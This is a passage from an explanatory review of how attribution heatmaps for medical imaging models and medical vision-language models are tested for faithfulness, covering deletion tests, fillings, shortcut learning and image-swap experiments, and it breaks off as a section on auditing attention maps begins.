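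The seven methods were Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM (which uses the network's activations without gradients), integrated gradients, DeepLift, LRP and occlusion. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best, but all seven did worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM's average intersection over union was 24.0% below the benchmark in the published version and 26.6% below it in the preprint. Its hit rate in the preprint was 29.4% below the benchmark.

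The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the preprint reports an intersection over union 76.2% below the benchmark and a hit rate 65.9% below. Grad-CAM generally performed worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one film.

Grad-CAM's low resolution probably explains part of this. If a film is 320 by 320 pixels, DenseNet121's last feature maps have only 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A round nodule 16 pixels wide has an area of about 200 pixels. Even if the network used only the nodule and the map marked a single cell, the intersection over union would be at most 200/1,024, or about 0.20.

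For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's intersection over union was 56.1% above the human benchmark. This may reflect radiologists' disagreement about where a hazy area ends more than the quality of the maps. Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the results as a warning about using heatmaps in the clinic. The warning is reasonable if radiologists would use the maps to find disease, because a map that highlights the wrong place doesn't help them, whatever the cause. But the results don't show that the maps misrepresent the networks, since, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge, the fault could lie with either the network or the attribution method.

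The most lasting part of the work is probably CheXlocalize, a set of the radiologists' outlines that the researchers released for further studies. Developers can use it to test maps from newer models, including foundation models, without commissioning their own outlines.

### Alzheimer's maps and 77 earlier studies

Alzheimer's disease shrinks tissue in several parts of the brain, and a radiologist can't draw a border around the damage. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that most earlier studies judged attribution maps for Alzheimer's by eye.

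Comparisons with expert opinion can be very easy to pass. In *Dominating Alzheimer's disease diagnosis with deep learning on sMRI and DTI-MD* (2024), Grad-CAM highlighted the cortex and the ventricles, and physicians on the research team said that both matter in Alzheimer's. But the cortex covers the whole outer surface of the brain, so few maps would fail. Agreement between studies can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, describes three studies whose maps all highlighted the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. At least two of the three used scans from the same database, with 344 people in each study.

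*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2022; published in *NeuroImage* in 2023) quantitatively compared heatmaps with a meta-analysis of 77 studies that had looked for shrinkage at each point in the brain. These studies covered 1,699 people with Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment and 2,118 healthy people. The researchers trained convolutional networks on separate scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy people, and averaged the test maps from each of three methods: LRP, integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM.

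They measured agreement with the Dice overlap, a close relative of intersection over union:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the shape obtained from the heatmap and $B$ is the region from the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis map is smooth, so the researchers tried 17 levels of smoothing on each heatmap, including no smoothing, and 50 thresholds at each level. This gave 850 shapes per heatmap to compare with $B$.

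All three methods overlapped with the reference more than the weights of a support vector machine, a simpler linear model, and integrated gradients overlapped the most. This overlap is good evidence that the averaged maps contain real information about Alzheimer's, since the reference came from other people's scans.

Like the other measures, a Dice score needs to be compared with a chance level. Suppose the grey matter has 600,000 voxels and the reference region covers 60,000 of them. A shape covering all the grey matter would score 2 × 60,000/660,000, or 0.18, without locating anything. Trying 850 shapes also gives each method many chances to match the reference, whereas a doctor looking at one patient's map has no reference to adjust it to.

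The ranking of the three methods is harder to interpret. The meta-analysis tests each voxel separately for an association with the disease, while a network can ignore any voxel that repeats information from others. Wang and colleagues assume that the regions the meta-analysis identifies and those the network uses should overlap if the disease is localised and the network concentrates on a limited set of relevant regions. But if the network used only half of the affected tissue, a faithful map would mark only that half, and a less faithful map that marked all of it would rank higher.

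### Faithful maps and standard maps of brain activity

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, tested whether maps that match published findings are also faithful. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Their networks had to work out what a person was doing or feeling from three datasets:

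- **Movement.** 44 people moved their left or right hand, their left or right foot, or their tongue. Average accuracy was 96.2%.
- **Images.** 44 people looked at bodies, faces, places or tools during a memory task. Accuracy was 77.8%.
- **Pain and rejection.** 58 people felt heat on the forearm or looked at a photograph of a former partner. Accuracy was 89.3%.

The researchers tested nine attribution methods in three ways. For plausibility, they compared the maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which relates each voxel's activity to the task separately, and with NeuroQuery, which predicts activity patterns from 13,459 publications. For faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels to zero and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. They also ran the weight and label randomisation tests. For the label test, they trained networks for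 1,000 rounds on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels with 76–95% accuracy but stayed close to chance on new data.

| Method | Agrees with standard brain maps | Faithful in the deletion test | Passes both randomisation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLift, integrated gradients, LRP, input times gradient | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Yes |
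| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |

No method was both faithful and in agreement with the standard maps. A "No" in the table is relative, because the researchers compared each method statistically with DeepLift. Failing the randomisation test therefore doesn't mean that a method ignored the model. Binder and colleagues' objection also applies here, since lower similarity after randomisation isn't necessarily better.

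Thomas and colleagues explain the trade-off as a result of redundancy. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, so a network may need only some of them. If 100 voxels respond to faces and the network uses only 20, a perfectly faithful map marks those 20 and misses the other 80. They suggest that gradient-based methods mark a broader set because they measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

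This explains why a faithful map can disagree with the standard one, but probably not why the gradient agreed better, since the gradient is also zero for any voxel the network ignores completely. The deletion test itself may be part of the reason. As in the two-spot example, setting one input of a linear model to zero lowers the output by exactly its input-times-gradient score. All five methods that passed the deletion test, and none of the four that failed, multiply by the voxel's value or its difference from a reference, or do something very similar. So the test partly favored methods that calculate nearly the same quantity it measures.

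The researchers recommend reference-based methods, especially DeepLift SHAP, for understanding a model, and gradient-based methods for studying the brain. Their introduction says that DeepLift and integrated gradients also did well in the randomisation tests, but their overview of the results marks both as failing. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022), also recommended LRP and SmoothGrad. The journal version's introduction no longer recommends LRP or SmoothGrad, and it mentions the randomisation tests, which the earlier introduction did not.

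The second recommendation is a bit circular. Researchers who choose a method because its maps resemble the results of the standard analysis will mostly learn what they could have learned from that analysis. Thomas and colleagues partly accept this, since they suggest that simpler models would suffice for many such studies.

The researchers' published reference, NeuroQuery, didn't distinguish left from right movements, so they used one map for both hands and one for both feet. That comparison would barely penalise a map that marked the wrong side of the brain.

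### How often researchers check their maps

Most published maps have had much less scrutiny than these. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of breast, lung and brain cancer:

| How the studies validated their explanations | Studies | Share of all 371 |
|---|---|---|
| In any form | 193 | 52% |
| Mainly with experts or users | 104 | 28% |
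| With a mixture of methods | 74 | 20% |
| With quantitative measures | 10 | 3% |
| Against clinical or biological knowledge | 8 | 2% |
| Not at all | 178 | 48% |

The mixed studies usually included expert feedback as well, so experts may have been involved in nearly half of all the studies. The checks were often informal, and most didn't test whether the explanations were faithful. Even the ten quantitative studies mostly used metrics such as AUC, which measure the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations.

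Attributions seem to be checked less rigorously in psychiatry. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 studies that used graph neural networks, which treat the brain as a set of regions joined by connections. The studies used attribution scores to propose signs of autism, depression, schizophrenia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Only six used objective measures to test whether the proposed signs were robust. The usual check was to look for earlier publications that mentioned the same regions.

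That check is weak because the literature on the brain is large. Suppose a brain atlas has 116 regions and earlier papers have linked half of them to a disorder. If a researcher picks five regions at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one has a supporting paper and a 50% chance that three or more do. For a literature check to be useful, researchers would need to list the expected regions before computing the maps, then compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

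Chan and colleagues found that the highlighted features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder. Among 42 autism studies, a few broad regions, such as the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, came up in more than three, but no specific connection between regions matched exactly across studies. The differences could come from the attribution methods, but the studies also used different networks, brain atlases and groups of patients.

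### Three explanations for a mismatch

When a map marks something that experts wouldn't, there are three main possibilities:

- The map is wrong, and the model didn't use the marked area.
- The map is right, and the model uses a shortcut.
- The map is right, and the model has found a real sign of disease that experts don't know about.

The overlap score is equally low in all three cases. The results for medical devices on chest X-rays are a good example. The networks were excellent at detecting tubes and other devices, with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest-scoring pixel of the Grad-CAM map lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. Perhaps the networks did use the devices and Grad-CAM was too coarse to mark a thin tube. Or perhaps they used a shortcut. Very ill patients are more likely to have tubes and to need an X-ray in bed, so a network could do well by recognising bedside films. (An unknown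 sign is hardly possible here, since everyone knows what a tube looks like.)

To test whether the model uses the marked area, a tester can first change that area realistically and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the laterality markers. For the devices, a tester could digitally remove the tube from some films and make equally large edits elsewhere on others. If the output falls only when the tube is removed, the network used the tube, and the map was wrong to highlight other areas instead.

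The tester should also change the marked and expected areas together. Suppose the output is 0.90, changing either area alone lowers it to about 0.87, and changing both lowers it to 0.30. The model then uses both areas, and either one is nearly enough to maintain the output. Testing only the marked area would have wrongly suggested that this area didn't matter.

**Accuracy without the shortcut.** If the model uses the unexpected area, the next step is to test it on patients for whom the suspected shortcut doesn't predict the label. In the X-ray example, these could be people with and without tubes who all had bedside films. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the model relies on the shortcut. If the tester doesn't suspect a particular shortcut, data from several new hospitals are the best substitute. But they won't reveal a shortcut found at every hospital, such as the drain used to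 treat a collapsed lung.

To show that a feature is a real sign of disease, researchers need to define it, measure it in new patients without using the model, and compare people with and without the disease. The two groups should be similar in age, sex, scanner and treatment. Scans from before diagnosis are especially useful because treatment can't have caused the difference. The comparison also distinguishes a sign of disease from a suppressor variable, an easily overlooked fourth possibility.

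| Explanation | Changing the marked area | Testing where the shortcut fails | Measuring the feature in new, matched patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | Output hardly changes | Says nothing about the map | Says nothing about the map |
| Shortcut | Output changes | Accuracy falls | No link with the disease |
| Unknown sign | Output changes | Accuracy holds | Link with the disease |
| Suppressor | Output changes | Accuracy holds if the noise stays similar | No link by itself |

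Researchers should probably be slow to conclude that a model has found an unknown sign of disease. Chan and colleagues report that few proposed biomarkers prove effective in the clinic. Models also have many shortcuts available. For example, Thomas and colleagues mention that an fMRI model could recognise patients because they move their heads more in the scanner.

Separating the explanations can be difficult even with good experiments. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, suspected that networks were using the brain's outline. Before training, researchers often use software to remove the skull from each scan, which leaves a sharp edge around the brain. The team used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's and 990 of healthy people, and retrained the same network on different versions of them:

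| Version of the scans | Accuracy with the skull | Accuracy without the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Normal greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white only, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white only, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white only, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

With the skull removed from the scans, the networks did about as well on black-and-white images as on grayscale ones, so they didn't need the fine differences in brightness between tissues. The LRP maps also highlighted the contours of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that removing the skull had created a shortcut.

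The retraining shows that shape was enough for the task. It is less clear that shape was a shortcut, because Alzheimer's changes the shape of the brain, and the researchers chose their thresholds to preserve signs of shrinkage. Removing the skull may also have helped simply by taking away irrelevant detail. The maps don't settle the question, because they came from an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions, and Siegel and colleagues suspect that such rules favour edges on brain scans.

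To test whether the networks rely on the edge that the software creates around each brain, researchers could align all the brains and cut them out with the same mask. The outer edge would then be identical for everyone, but the shrinkage inside would remain visible. If accuracy stayed near 82%, the networks wouldn't need the edge. If it fell towards 71%, the case for a shortcut would be much stronger.

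## Removing what the map highlights

Swapping a marker or digitally removing a tube takes careful editing, and the tester has to know what to edit. Deletion and insertion tests are cruder, but a program can run them on thousands of images. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined both in the form that most researchers now use. A deletion test works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their scores in the map.
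2. Replace the highest-ranked patches with a filling, such as black, and run the model again.
3. Replace the next patches as well, and continue until none of the image is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the output should fall early, so a small area is good. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is good. With $f_k$ as the output after step $k$ of $K$, the area is

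$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

Suppose a scan has four patches. The model's output for "tumour" is 0.1, plus 0.5 if patch A is visible and another 0.3 if patch B is visible. Patches C and D make no difference.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (a correct map) | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Random (average over all orders) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.500 |
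| D, C, B, A (the map reversed) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.725 |

A deletion area is hard to interpret without a random order of pixels as a control. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Grad-CAM on one convolutional network had a deletion area of 0.486, close to the 0.498 for a random order. Attention rollout on a transformer had an area of 0.221, against 0.480 for a random order. Even a map that clearly beats the control may not mark signs of disease, because suppressor variables also pass deletion tests.

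### The filling can break the model

Deletion tests share occlusion's main weakness, that the model may react to the filling itself. Suppose that in the four-patch example a single black square anywhere cuts the model's output to 0.1. Every order of removal then gives the outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and an area of 0.20. This area is better than the correct map's 0.275, but it does not depend on the map.

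In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information therefore remained in the damaged photographs, and the original network failed mainly because they were so unlike the ones it was trained on.

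The errors also follow a pattern. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes a convolutional network that increasingly answered "maze" or "crossword puzzle" when patches of photographs were blacked out, an effect the paper calls missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A transformer correctly found a tumour on a brain MRI, but changed its answer to "healthy" when other parts of the scan were blacked out and the tumour was left visible. If a model is biased towards "healthy" in this way, blacking out parts of a scan will quickly lower its output for "tumour" in ill patients, whatever the map marks, and will barely change its output for "healthy" in healthy people.

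Testers can check for this before they run a deletion test. They mask random patches in many scans and compare how often the model predicts each class before ($q_c$) and after ($p_c$), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If the model calls 50% of intact scans healthy and 90% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.37. Equal frequencies would give zero. Some shift is legitimate because a random mask will sometimes cover the tumour.

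*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods and found that their ranking in the deletion test also changed greatly with the filling. The paper proves that this can happen even with a linear model. For example, if $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$. The best order then removes $x_2$ first, which is the order given by an input-times-gradient map. Adding random noise to a feature instead has twice as large an effect for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, so the plain gradient gives the best order.

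Insertion rankings changed much less when the filling changed, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more trustworthy. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were unfamiliar to the network, so a method can score well partly by restoring a recognisable picture quickly.

### Retraining, better fillings and attention masking

**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, train new networks on the result, and measure how far accuracy falls. The new networks have trained on images with missing pixels, so unfamiliarity with such images no longer lowers their accuracy. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but squaring the scores before averaging them made it far better than random.

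The experiment required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, which is infeasible for most foundation models. A tester could retrain only the small classifier on top of a frozen encoder, but the encoder would still be processing images unlike those it was trained on. The test also examines new networks instead of the one that produced the maps. If an image contains the same information twice, the new networks can learn to use the copy that remains, and a map that correctly marked what the original network used will look wrong.

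Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in that the shape of the hole can reveal the answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the correct side of every image. A new network trained on these images can use the hole to predict the answer, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. The same could happen when the task is to tell whether the left or right lung has collapsed.

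Rong and colleagues fill in each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to see. They found that this made retraining unnecessary, saving up to 99% of the computation. Image generators can produce more realistic fillings, but Picard and colleagues warn against them with the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the generator replaces it with more snow, and the network's output doesn't fall. A medical model that recognises a scanner by its noise could cause the same problem, because a generator would copy the noise from the surrounding tissue.

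Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual fillings, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose making a separate filling for each model, an image optimised so that the features reaching the model's last layer are all zero. It removed more information and produced less strange images than the fillings they compared it with.

**Attention masking.** Transformers offer a way to avoid filling altogether. A patch $i$ draws on every other patch $j$ with a weight calculated from a score $s_{ij}$, and the tester can simply leave the removed patches out of the calculation:

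$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{kept}} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The removed patches then have no influence on the rest. Jain and colleagues got much the same effect by dropping the patches from the input. They chose which patches to remove using the model's own LIME maps, maps from other networks or random maps. A convolutional network's predictions changed at about the same rate whichever map they used, if they filled the removed patches with black. When they dropped patches from a transformer's input instead, removing those chosen by the model's own maps changed its predictions the most, and removing random ones had little effect.

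This is probably the best option for a transformer, but it may not be neutral, because a model that has only processed complete images may react to missing patches. Sridhar and colleagues report that their own remedy, a small linear correction of the model's outputs, often reduced the bias more than changing a transformer to accept attention masks. They fit the correction so that the output for a masked image matches the output for the intact one. A deletion test would then examine the corrected model, which has been partly fitted to keep its output the same when evidence is removed.

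When a pathology model treats a slide as a collection of tiles, a tester can remove tiles without having to fill the gaps. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) describes such a test on lung cancer slides. Removing the 256 highest-ranked tiles lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.090 for one model and 0.001 for another. The second result could mean that the ranking was poor, or that the remaining tiles contained plenty of tumour.

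### The breast MRI study

In a September 2026 study, Poolpol and colleagues directly compared fillings. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their model passes each slice of the scan through DINOv3, a general image encoder pretrained without labels, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction.

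The researchers tested seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the attention weights. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and its relative HiResCAM. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the model's confidence. The table shows the deletion areas for the methods that explain one class at a time.

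| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. A tester who tried only black filling might have concluded that all the maps were useless, and one who left out the random order might have thought they were all good.

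The black scores are all slightly above 0.333. That is the average confidence you would expect over three classes if the model gave the same answer to every scan, so it had probably stopped responding to the image after the first few removals. But the researchers had scaled the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and set black to −10, below the range of every test scan. Filling with each scan's own lowest brightness worked much better, so the results don't rule out every dark filling.

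Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking more reliable partly because it separated the methods more clearly. This is weak evidence by itself, since a biased test can also separate methods. The score for the random order is better evidence, because removing random patches should do limited damage at first, and the area stayed above 0.5 only with attention masking.

**Class-specific and general maps.** A deletion test measures the model's confidence in one diagnosis, so maps made for that diagnosis have an advantage. Last-layer attention and attention rollout aren't specific to a class. To compare the two kinds fairly, the researchers also made a general version of each gradient-based map by averaging its maps for the three classes.

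| Method | Deletion area, map for one class | Deletion area, general map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

The two leading methods lost much or all of their lead, and the general version of Grad-CAM was barely better than the random order (0.512). Plain attention from the last layer did about as well as the best general maps. The researchers conclude that part of class-specific methods' advantage comes from the class information and not from how they compute the scores. This seems right, although the general versions also used absolute gradients, so some of Grad-CAM's loss may come from ignoring the signs.

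The study covers one task and one type of model, and that model was right only 57% of the time. A poor model's confidence has less room to fall, and the ranking of methods may differ for a better model. The paper also gives GMAR two scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for what appears to be the same test with attention masking. The discrepancy doesn't affect the two leading methods, but it is larger than many of the differences between lower-ranked methods.

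An earlier study shows why the random order matters when testers compare models. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on four transformers with blood cell and breast ultrasound images. They report that Grad-CAM consistently outperformed gradient attention rollout, but in their tables rollout had the better deletion score in four of the eight comparisons. They also conclude that DINO is the easiest model to explain, because Grad-CAM's deletion area was lowest for it (0.27 on blood cells). The area would also be low for a model whose predictions fail easily when any patches are removed, and they report no random-order result that would distinguish the two explanations.

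### Children's lung sounds

Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, combined a deletion test with several other checks on one model. They used LoRA to adapt HeAR, a foundation model for health-related audio, to 19,693 sounds from 736 children. Physicians had marked where each sound began and ended. The adapted model separated normal from abnormal sounds with an AUC of 0.95, and separated normal sounds, crackles and wheezes equally well. It couldn't usefully predict the child's disease (AUC 0.58), and the checks on the maps cover only the two sound tasks.

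The model receives each two-second clip as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The researchers made occlusion maps for the correct class, filling each of the 96 patches in turn with the clip's median value. These are the results for sounds that the model classified correctly:

| Check | Normal or abnormal | Type of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, in the map's order | 0.605 | 0.507 |
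| Deletion area, in random order | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Median correlation with maps from a re-initialised head | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Median correlation with integrated gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Share of attribution inside the marked sound | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Share of the clip that the sound fills | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The maps beat the random order by 0.114 and 0.182. However, the deletion test was easy for these maps, because the researchers had ranked the patches by how much the output fell when each one was replaced with the same filling as in the test. The result mostly confirms that the effects of single patches roughly add up when many are removed together.

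The other checks were less favourable. Re-initialising the classification head changed the maps a lot, as it should. But on the first task, the original maps were more similar to those from the random head than to integrated gradients on the trained model. Akbasli and Serin therefore advise caution with individual maps. Per second of audio, the marked sound got only about 1.7 times as much attribution as the rest of the clip on the first task, and 1.2 times on the second. Akbasli and Serin don't present the maps as locating the abnormal sound.

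A faithful map might mark the rest of the clip because the model could have used information there. The researchers had padded each sound with faint artificial noise, so the amount of padding revealed the sound's length, and length alone separated normal from abnormal sounds with an AUC of 0.78. For normal sounds on the first task, 67.9% of the attribution was at frequencies above the cutoff of the researchers' filter, even though almost no sound remained there.

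They tested both suspicions by retraining the model on altered audio. Replacing the padding with real surrounding audio changed the AUC by −0.006 on each task, and blanking out the high frequencies changed it by 0.002 or less. A model can therefore perform about as well with either clue removed, although the original model may still use them.

### What to fix before the test

A deletion score depends on so many choices that a robustness specification would have to settle at least four of them in advance:

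- **Filling.** The specification should name the exact value or procedure, and require a check that random masking doesn't push the model towards one class. For a transformer, attention masking is a sensible default.
- **Patch size.** A 224 by 224 image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels but only 49 of 32 by 32. Small holes may remove little, because a good model can guess the missing detail from the surroundings, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues didn't use blurring for deletion. Large patches can remove a small lesion together with healthy tissue. With attention masking, the patches have to match the model's own.
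- **Target output.** The tester can follow the probability of the correct class or of the predicted one. If a model calls a malignant tumour benign, removing the misleading patches lowers "benign" and may raise "malignant", so the same map can pass with one target and fail with the other. For a model that answers in text, such as a chest X-ray model tested by covering patches, someone must also decide which words to score.
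- **Control.** The random order needs the same model, filling and patch size as the map. Another patient's map is a useful second control. Random patches leave scattered holes while most maps remove one connected area, and this difference alone could affect the model.

Reporting the early part of the curve separately also helps, as Poolpol and colleagues did for the first 30% of removals. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion maps initially lowered the output faster than removing those ranked highest by the new method, but this reversed after about 20% of the pixels had been removed. A doctor looks mainly at the brightest areas of a heatmap, so the start of the curve probably matters most.

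The developer should settle these choices before picking an attribution method, because a method can also be trained to score well on the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes one trained directly on deletion and insertion scores. Such a method may well find the patches that matter, but its score on the same test isn't independent evidence that it does, so a tester would need to repeat the test with a filling not used in training.

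## Testing the heatmaps of medical vision-language models

A breast MRI classifier receives only a scan, so any difference between two patients' results must come from their scans. A vision-language model also receives a question, and it may be able to produce a plausible answer from the question alone. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there fluid around the lungs?" for every X-ray, its answer doesn't depend on the X-ray, and any heatmap for that answer is misleading. Testers should therefore check that the model uses the image before they test its heatmaps.

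Output length also complicates these tests, because a model may write several sentences of reasoning before its answer, and each sentence can depend on a different part of the image.

### Answers that don't depend on the image

Models answer without an image more often than one would expect from their benchmark scores. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models from late 2025 about images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The models in *CheXthought* (2026) reported signs of disease every time they received no X-ray.

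Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to any X-rays, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a fluent description of an X-ray isn't evidence that the model used the image.

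Removing the image doesn't show whether a model uses it when it is there, because the model might guess only when the image is missing. Swapping the image tests this more directly. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 questions based on a medical journal's image quizzes and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers treat this as a sign of brittle visual reasoning, but it is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%.

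Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran the most thorough swap test so far in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026). They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question about a finding fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

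| System | Correct answers that changed, same-label X-ray | Correct answers that changed, opposite-label X-ray | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Image-only classifier (RAD-DINO) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

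LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so a heatmap for it could at most explain small changes in its confidence. Mistral's answers depended on the image, but they changed about equally often whether or not the finding changed. The other four systems' answers depended on the finding to some extent.

Lotfinia and colleagues stress that these four models kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray required the opposite answer. But the models may have used the new X-ray and misread it. A model that reads X-rays correctly about 60% of the time would also keep about 40% of its answers. The researchers also note that the gap between the two swap columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays. The swap test therefore largely measures how well a model reads X-rays, and it is most informative about image use when none of the model's answers change.

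The mix of questions can hide all of this. In 452 of the questions, the finding was present, so a program that always answered "yes" would have got 100% of them right. A text-only version of MedGemma got 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4.

The researchers used the same 452 questions to test whether the answers depended on the relevant part of the image. They placed a black rectangle over the region that a radiologist had marked, then over an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position in the other half of the chest. Covering the marked region changed 29.8% of Gemma-4's correct answers, and covering the other area changed 9.6%. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%.

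The image-only classifier had the highest balanced accuracy of the eight systems, yet only 6.3% of its correct answers changed when the researchers covered the marked region. This may be because it defaults to "yes". When the researchers replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the classifier answered "yes" at least three quarters of the time, whereas Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 either answered "no" or gave no answer. The correct answer to all 452 questions was "yes", so damaging the image would tend to change these three models' answers but not the classifier's. The control rectangle corrects for some of this bias, but the raw rates are a poor way to compare models.

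### Three tests of attention maps

An audit from July 2026 tested the heatmaps themselves. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google: the original, one fine-tuned with LoRA on five of its 34 layers, and one fine-tuned on all 34. They added LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialise in chest X-rays, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two ordinary convolutional classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as controls. The audit had three main tests:

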